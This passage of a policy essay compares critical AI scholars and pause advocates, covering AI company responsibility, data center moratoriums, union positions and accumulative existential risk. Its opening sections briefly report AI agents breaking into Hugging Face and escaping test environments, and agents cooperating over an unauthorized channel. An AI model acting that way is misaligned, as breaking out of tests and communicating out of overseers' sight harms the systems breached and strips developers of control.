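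The security specialists Hall (2026) consulted for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* wanted tighter oversight, not panic. Their advice suits the break-ins, which show that developers can lose control of capable systems for a time, though people did regain it. The break-ins cannot establish Hubinger's 10% figure for extinction, or any other.

### Responsibility for capable systems

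Gebru contrasted "faulty, unreliable" systems with "superpowerful" ones, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a routine test were both unreliable and powerful. Critics can therefore argue that companies should be held responsible without assuming that AI is weak, and some writers did so in September.

The computer scientist Talia Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, treated AI tools as powerful and said that companies use that power to "launder responsibility" to the things they build. Ringer began with a declaration that 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, had signed by then. In the declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", Terence Tao and colleagues (September 2026) accepted that AI could solve major problems. They objected to companies using famous problems to show off their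 models and rushing out the results, which leaves mathematicians with less say over their field and, they argued, holds back understanding. Ringer noted that the title seems to blame the AI, although the text blames the companies.

Ringer applied the same reasoning to the Hugging Face attack. Companies say their tools may disempower humanity while making deliberate decisions that disempower other people. An AI that can prove theorems makes this criticism more urgent, because its owner has more power to misuse.

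Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) likewise accepted that agents had escaped from their test environments but called the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. Bender had long objected to such language, and in June she and Nanna Inie had published advice on avoiding it.

Hanna and Maréchal were right that a company remains answerable for what its agents do. But assigning responsibility does not explain what went wrong, and the people responsible need to know that to fix it. Anthropic's error in setting up its tests was an ordinary human mistake, and careful staff could prevent the next one. METR's account of agents cooperating over an unauthorized channel, and Anthropic's finding that its models discounted evidence, point to faults in the models' behavior. Developers would have to correct those faults in training, which they cannot yet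 do reliably. A court that considered only the configuration error would overlook the negligence connected to these faults.

The suspicion that people who work on future AI do not care about people harmed today also has at least one clear counterexample. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, alignment researcher Alex Turner (2026) describes resigning over the laboratory's terms for military use of AI, which he considered weaker than OpenAI's. After the death of Alex Pretti in January 2026, he looked into how large technology companies support American immigration enforcement, hoping to reduce the harm that enforcement does. The essay recounts how institutions dropped their ethical promises under pressure, and Gebru would probably find little to dispute in that account. Turner's resignation was a sacrifice, but a single case does not show how common such choices are among alignment researchers.

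### Critics who joined and critics who held out

A few people from the critical side have supported campaigns to stop advanced AI, including Émile Torres, who backed Stop AI, and Meredith Whittaker, who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Neither had to change their view of AI to do so. Torres already accepted the idea of a moratorium, and a critic of the industry could endorse much of the declaration without fearing human extinction.

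The break-ins and the proofs did not soften Bender and Hanna's opinion of the safety movement. Bender's January newsletter article, "Resistance Isn't Denialism", accused AI's promoters of trying to erase the work of people who resist it, according to Bender and Hanna's podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. By September Futrelle was using the word "deniers" from the left. The description of a November episode of the podcast accuses leading Democrats of responding to the midterm elections by seeking closer ties to the technology industry and to "AI safety" grifters.

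They did welcome other kinds of resistance. The newsletter advised patients to refuse when doctors ask to record their appointments, and covered a one-day strike by journalists at ProPublica, whose managers would not rule out layoffs because of AI. On the May podcast Hanna called local campaigns against data centers "great", and the November description noted with approval that voters had rejected the data center buildout. Bender and Hanna value these campaigns because they protect water, electricity and land. But developers need data centers to train larger models, so each one a town blocks also makes it a little harder to build the systems that pause advocates want to stop.

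## Where the two refusals agree and where they part

Critical computing scholars and pause advocates can support the same local ban while disagreeing on most of the basic questions about a refusal: what it covers, who decides, why, who has to prove what, how long it lasts and what would end it.

### Six questions about a refusal

The clearest texts on the pause side are the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and its 2025 statement on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez quote both in *Section by Section* (2026), the summary of their bill to halt data center construction. Critical computing scholars have no single comparable text, so the middle column of the table draws on San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition, the joint statement against the 2023 letter, and a statement by the AAUP, the professors' association, which supports the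 data center bill.

| Question | Critical computing scholars and their allies | Pause advocates |
|---|---|---|
| What do they refuse? | A system or a use of it, at any size. San Francisco's departments could not "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition | In 2023, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4"; in 2025, "the development of superintelligence" |
| Who may decide? | The people a system affects. The AAUP wants technology "governed democratically, sustainably, and in service of working people" | The laboratories; if they fail to act, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium" |
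| Why? | Harms that "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" | The risk of "loss of control of our civilization" |
| Who must prove what? | Builders must show that a system should exist and that the people it affects accept it | Builders must show that a system is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" |
| For how long? | Usually with no end date | In 2023, "at least 6 months"; in 2025, until two conditions hold |
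| What would lift the refusal? | Consent or new public protections in some cases, nothing in others | "Broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in" |

Critical computing scholars and pause advocates agree most closely on the burden of proof. Companies normally release a product and leave others to show that it does harm, whereas both groups would make the company justify the product first. But they would ask for different evidence. Test results could in principle persuade a pause advocate that a system is safe, but they could not show a critical scholar that a welfare office ought to score its claimants.

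Both groups also reject the idea that nobody can stop AI. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) objects to stories that "present technology as advancing independently from human activity and interests", and Katja Grace made a similar complaint about her own circle in 2022. But the paper also describes people who want to shape a different technology, whereas a pause advocate may be content with the same technology once it is safe.

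The two groups differ less than one might expect on how long a halt should last. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute, a leading critical institute, asks for a "time-bound" halt to construction. On the pause side, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, called in November 2026 for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Hendrycks said he had favored narrow technical rules until companies spent years blocking them. He would exempt narrow models, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, and let laboratories keep selling access to their existing models.

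The two refusals differ most in what would end them. The 2025 statement sets two conditions for lifting its prohibition, scientific consensus and public support, and only the first is technical. The public could withhold its support for any reason. If it objected that a few firms would own the system, the prohibition would stay in place on grounds that critical scholars share. But a majority might well approve a system that harms a minority, and people like the asylum seekers in Ruha Benjamin's article, who could not safely refuse a DNA test, usually cannot vote.

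### Four systems and two verdicts

A welfare office might use a model to predict which claimants are cheating, and the model might wrongly flag one ethnic group more often than others. The example is realistic, as *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* cites a 2024 Amnesty International report on surveillance and discrimination in Denmark's automated welfare state. Such a model can be small enough to run on an office computer, far below any limit on frontier AI, and Hendrycks's exemption for narrow models would cover it.

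Critical scholars would stop welfare offices from using a model to score people. Many of them think removing the bias would not be enough, because people who depend on the money cannot safely object to being scored. A pause advocate may dislike the model just as much, but a pause on new models would leave it in use. A pause could even make such systems more common, because laboratories that cannot earn money from the next model have more reason to sell the current one widely, including to welfare offices.

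Suppose a laboratory trained the most capable model in the world only on work whose makers had agreed to its use. Pause advocates would still object, since consent does not make a system controllable. The conditions in *Section by Section* for ending the data center moratorium do not include consent to training data either. Critical scholars would still ask about the energy, the workers who filter the data and the owners who profit, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres would object to any all-purpose system. Many scholars and pause advocates would therefore oppose the model for unrelated reasons. Artists would divide, and some of those both groups have courted would accept it. The Human Artistry Campaign, which asked for licenses, would have much of what it wanted.

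Asking every author for permission takes a long time, so a consent rule might also limit dataset size in practice, much like the documentation rule that Emily Bender and her co-authors proposed.

Pause advocates and critical computing scholars would disagree about a model that scientists agree is controllable but that three companies own. If the reason for the pause was loss of control, the pause has achieved its purpose and should end. A critical scholar may see the model as worse than an unreliable one, because a system that obeys its owners perfectly gives them more power over everyone else.

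Some pause advocates would also hesitate to lift a pause. Anthony Aguirre has listed extreme concentration of power among the dangers of AI, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration would prohibit AI monopolies. It is unclear whether they would keep a pause in force for that reason alone once safety researchers were satisfied. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wanted confidence that the effects of powerful AI would be positive, which could justify continuing a pause, but the protocols it proposed dealt only with safety.

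The groups have cooperated longest on autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) described years of shared effort on military AI by activists, lawyers and institutions from both sides, including the Future of Life Institute. As Charlie Harrison pointed out, a pause on frontier training would not stop these weapons, so the groups' agreement here is on a separate demand.

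The two groups' reasons overlap in part, because a machine that kills without a human decision does harm now and is also a small example of lost control. Their reasons differ for a weapon that strikes only the targets its commanders choose. The fear of losing control would be much weaker in that case, but a critical scholar would still ask who the commanders were and whom they had chosen to strike.

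### The campaigns against data centers

The campaign for a moratorium on data centers began with complaints about particular buildings. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) collects many of these complaints. Neighbors of a Meta data center in Newton County, Georgia, reported trouble with water pressure and quality, and the company reportedly used about 10% of the county's daily water. Near a Meta construction site in Louisiana, car crashes rose by 600% and the local elementary school closed its playground. Secrecy made people angrier. In Tucson, Arizona, county officials dealt with Amazon's developers for more than a year under an agreement not to reveal the company's involvement, and residents learned of the project only weeks before a vote on the land.

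By December 2025, towns or counties in at least fourteen states had adopted moratoriums. Early that month more than 200 groups, including churches in Louisiana and physicians in Texas, called for a national one, and Sanders soon joined them. Julie Bolthouse, who works for a conservation group in Virginia, said the aim was "to slow down and figure out what in the world we're actually doing", which a pause advocate could also have said about training AI.

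The AI Now Institute argues that local bans are not enough, because a data center in one town can raise electricity bills across a whole service region, and a developer who meets resistance can build next door. After a project met opposition in Memphis, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI moved it across the state line to Mississippi, where it would affect the same air and water. AI Now also cites a call by three Indigenous organizations for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands. The institute did not endorse the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but it recommends the bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez as a "strong example".

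The two announced their AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. According to *Section by Section*, it would stop the building or upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed a law that expressly ended the halt. It would cover any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale, and others that draw more than 20 megawatts and use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. The law that ended the halt would have to include:

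- **Safety:** government review and approval of AI products before release.
- **Work and wealth:** policies to prevent job losses, and a public share in the companies' gains.
- **Communities:** no increase in utility bills or environmental damage, no public subsidies, and a local right to reject a project.
- **Construction:** union labor at prevailing wages.

The bill would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable laws. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

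States moved faster than Congress, though a veto stopped a statewide moratorium in Maine. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose one, according to Jackson and Bernard's *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The moratorium suspends permits for up to a year for facilities that draw 50 megawatts or more, while the state writes rules to protect ratepayers, the grid and the environment. Weeks later Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new grid connections until an audit was complete, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026).

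Jacobin cites an Annenberg survey in which opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in March to 61% in July. Moratoriums have support in both parties. Brookings lists the Republican Nancy Mace and the Democrat Frank Pallone among the supporters in Congress, and Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted a one-year halt. Likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided the subject, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

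Bonatesta (2026) found in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, passing 27 measures against data centers and defeating 13 in favor. Nine of the 40 were non-binding, and others dealt with zoning or financial guarantees. Twenty banned or paused at least some construction, through five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine.

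Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributed the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organizers had fought for years. Advocates also keep demanding a halt where officials offer rules instead. Sundberg (2026) reported in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* that Governor Bob Ferguson of Washington supported tighter regulation in early December, and environmental justice advocates answered that at-risk communities needed a moratorium.

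### Where the building trades differ

The industry opposes all this. A lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". The construction unions are a harder problem for the campaigners, because the unions represent workers but side with the companies.

Their reason is jobs. In Levy (2026), *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, a union official in central Ohio estimated that data centers supply at least 40% of his members' working hours. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that had taken no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200. In April, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for a campus in Michigan. In May, the electricians' union, the IBEW, urged its members to lobby Congress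 against any ban on construction.

Other unions disagree with them and with one another. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that National Nurses United has signed on to the Sanders bill. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, wants a slowdown, but her union has not formally endorsed the bill. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) does not support a moratorium, although its affiliate the AAUP does. At its June convention the AFL-CIO, to which most of these unions belong, demanded that data centers use union labor, that technology companies pay for their share of energy and water, and that AI at work have guardrails. Nelson thought the resolution fell short.

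The AFT and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute had both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which includes a prohibition on superintelligence. No union member earns a living from superintelligence, but a halt to data centers would put thousands of members out of work.

Building trades leaders say they want good rules instead of bans. The Cleveland Building and Construction Trades Council's *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026) asks for "sensible regulations", and in January NABTU (2026) welcomed a Senate bill that set labor standards for the projects. But union opposition helped defeat bills regulating data centers in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. The unions appear to back rules that guarantee them work and to resist many that would make building slower or more expensive.

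Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, gave Levy a further argument. If his union refused to build data centers, he said, "the data centers would still be getting built". This is the arms race argument applied to construction. It is sound against a boycott by one union, because nonunion firms would take the contracts, but not against a law that stops every builder at once. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to compromise with the unions by requiring union labor once construction resumed, but that would not pay electricians during the halt.

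### What a data center moratorium would stop

Critical scholars and pause advocates can both support the moratorium, but they would gain different things from it. Stopping construction removes the threat to a town worried about water and electricity bills, but for someone who fears superintelligence, it only slows the growth of computing power. Existing data centers would keep running, and a laboratory could still train a larger model by using more of them or running them for longer. The bill would also block facilities that only run existing models, which Hendrycks would allow.

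Pause advocates do gain a halt that is easy to enforce, because inspectors can find a building that draws 50 megawatts without reading anyone's files. Constantin reports that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told the same panel as Hendrycks that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Critical scholars have their own reasons to dislike surveillance.

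The bill's sponsors have described its purpose in two ways. In March, Bernie Sanders's Senate office presented it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which cited the 2023 letter and said the safeguards would protect, among other things, "the future of humanity". In June, Ocasio-Cortez's House office replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability" in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). She still spoke of "existential harm", but to "our society". Climate campaigners have meanwhile borrowed the pause movement's slogan. Dream.Org's petition *Congress: Pause AI Until Climate & Communities are Considered* supports the same bill.

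New York's moratorium shows how little AI pause advocates might gain. Permits can resume once the state has good rules on electricity prices, water and noise, and none of those rules would address whether anyone can control the models inside the data centers.

### Ordinary harms that add up to catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on existential risk could give both groups the same reason to call for a stop. Most accounts of extinction risk describe a decisive event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) adds an accumulative kind, in which "smaller, lower-severity disruptions" weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

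In Kasirzadeh's account, a local fault, such as an error in a model that other systems depend on, spreads through the connections between them. Feedback then enlarges it, as when a government expands surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Beyond some threshold, institutions can no longer correct themselves, and a modest shock can bring down several at once. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

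Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, household devices are open to attack, states watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people cannot organize a response because they no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

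If this is right, someone who fears only extinction has a reason to oppose the biased welfare model, because it erodes trust in government. Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch had described a similar way that present harms could lead to catastrophe.

The story is a thought experiment, and the shock in it is not modest. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to measure or simulate such accumulation. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it is poor evidence for an irreversible collapse, since most economies recovered.

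A critical scholar has a more basic objection, which would stand even if the evidence were good. Under the theory, ordinary harms matter to existential risk because of what they might lead to. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. A few hundred claimants who wrongly lose their benefits in a stable, prosperous country would therefore count for little, however unjust their treatment. Benjamin and Gebru object to the injury itself. The theory gives pause advocates a reason to care about the harms the critics study, but that reason depends on the advocates' own measure of what matters.

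Kasirzadeh's argument does not lead to a shared halt either. Kasirzadeh recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation for decisive risks, and a network of regulators who watch their own sectors and share data, as financial regulators do, for accumulative ones. Those sector regulators may well leave a harmful system running while they monitor it.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on reasons

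Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrow from constitutional law the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people adopt a particular policy without settling the theory behind it, so nobody has to change their reasons. Such agreements suit urgent problems when people cannot soon resolve their disagreements. One of their examples is the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Another is the scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s, who kept to a few concrete goals and so helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defenses.

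In 2021, Stix and Maas suggested joint work on the publication of dangerous AI research, military uses of AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities manipulate people. Several later coalitions did what they advised, though their members may not have read the paper. Supporters of California's SB 1047 had different fears from one another, as do the people who want to stop data centers.

In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes the Sanders bill, charges that its sponsors began with the moratorium and then "cast a net of disparate fears" to win support. Gathering different reasons for one measure is not wrong in itself, and Stix and Maas recommend it. But Omaar also argues that none of the fears justifies a halt in construction, and that argument has some merit. Rules on electricity prices would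 protect household bills more directly, and a limit on training would do more to prevent loss of control, so the moratorium is a second-best remedy for several problems at once.

Stix and Maas listed the weaknesses of their own proposal. People may agree on a principle so vague that it changes nothing, or settle too early on one policy when more discussion would have produced a better one. An agreement can also break without warning, because nobody has worked out its limits.

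That last weakness is serious for a pause. A permanent ban can rest on any mixture of reasons, since nobody has to say when it stops. But a pause has to end, and whoever writes the conditions for ending it has to choose among the reasons. If it ends when scientists judge the models safe, the government will approve the controllable model that three companies own. Critical scholars would have helped set up a procedure that licenses what they refuse and that, like informed consent in Benjamin's account, favors approval. The companies, and a welfare office that bought the model, could also cite official approval against every later objection.

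One answer is to add conditions, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez did with jobs, wealth and the environment. But legislators can trade away each added condition. Even the full list would not cover some refusals, because a system can be "safe and effective" and still be something nobody should build.

The AI Now Institute offers a more practical answer: any federal moratorium that contains regulations should state that "nothing in this chapter shall preclude a state or local government" from setting stricter rules. A town could then keep refusing data centers after the national halt ended. The clause would not help a welfare claimant or an illustrator, who would each need a separate right to refuse.
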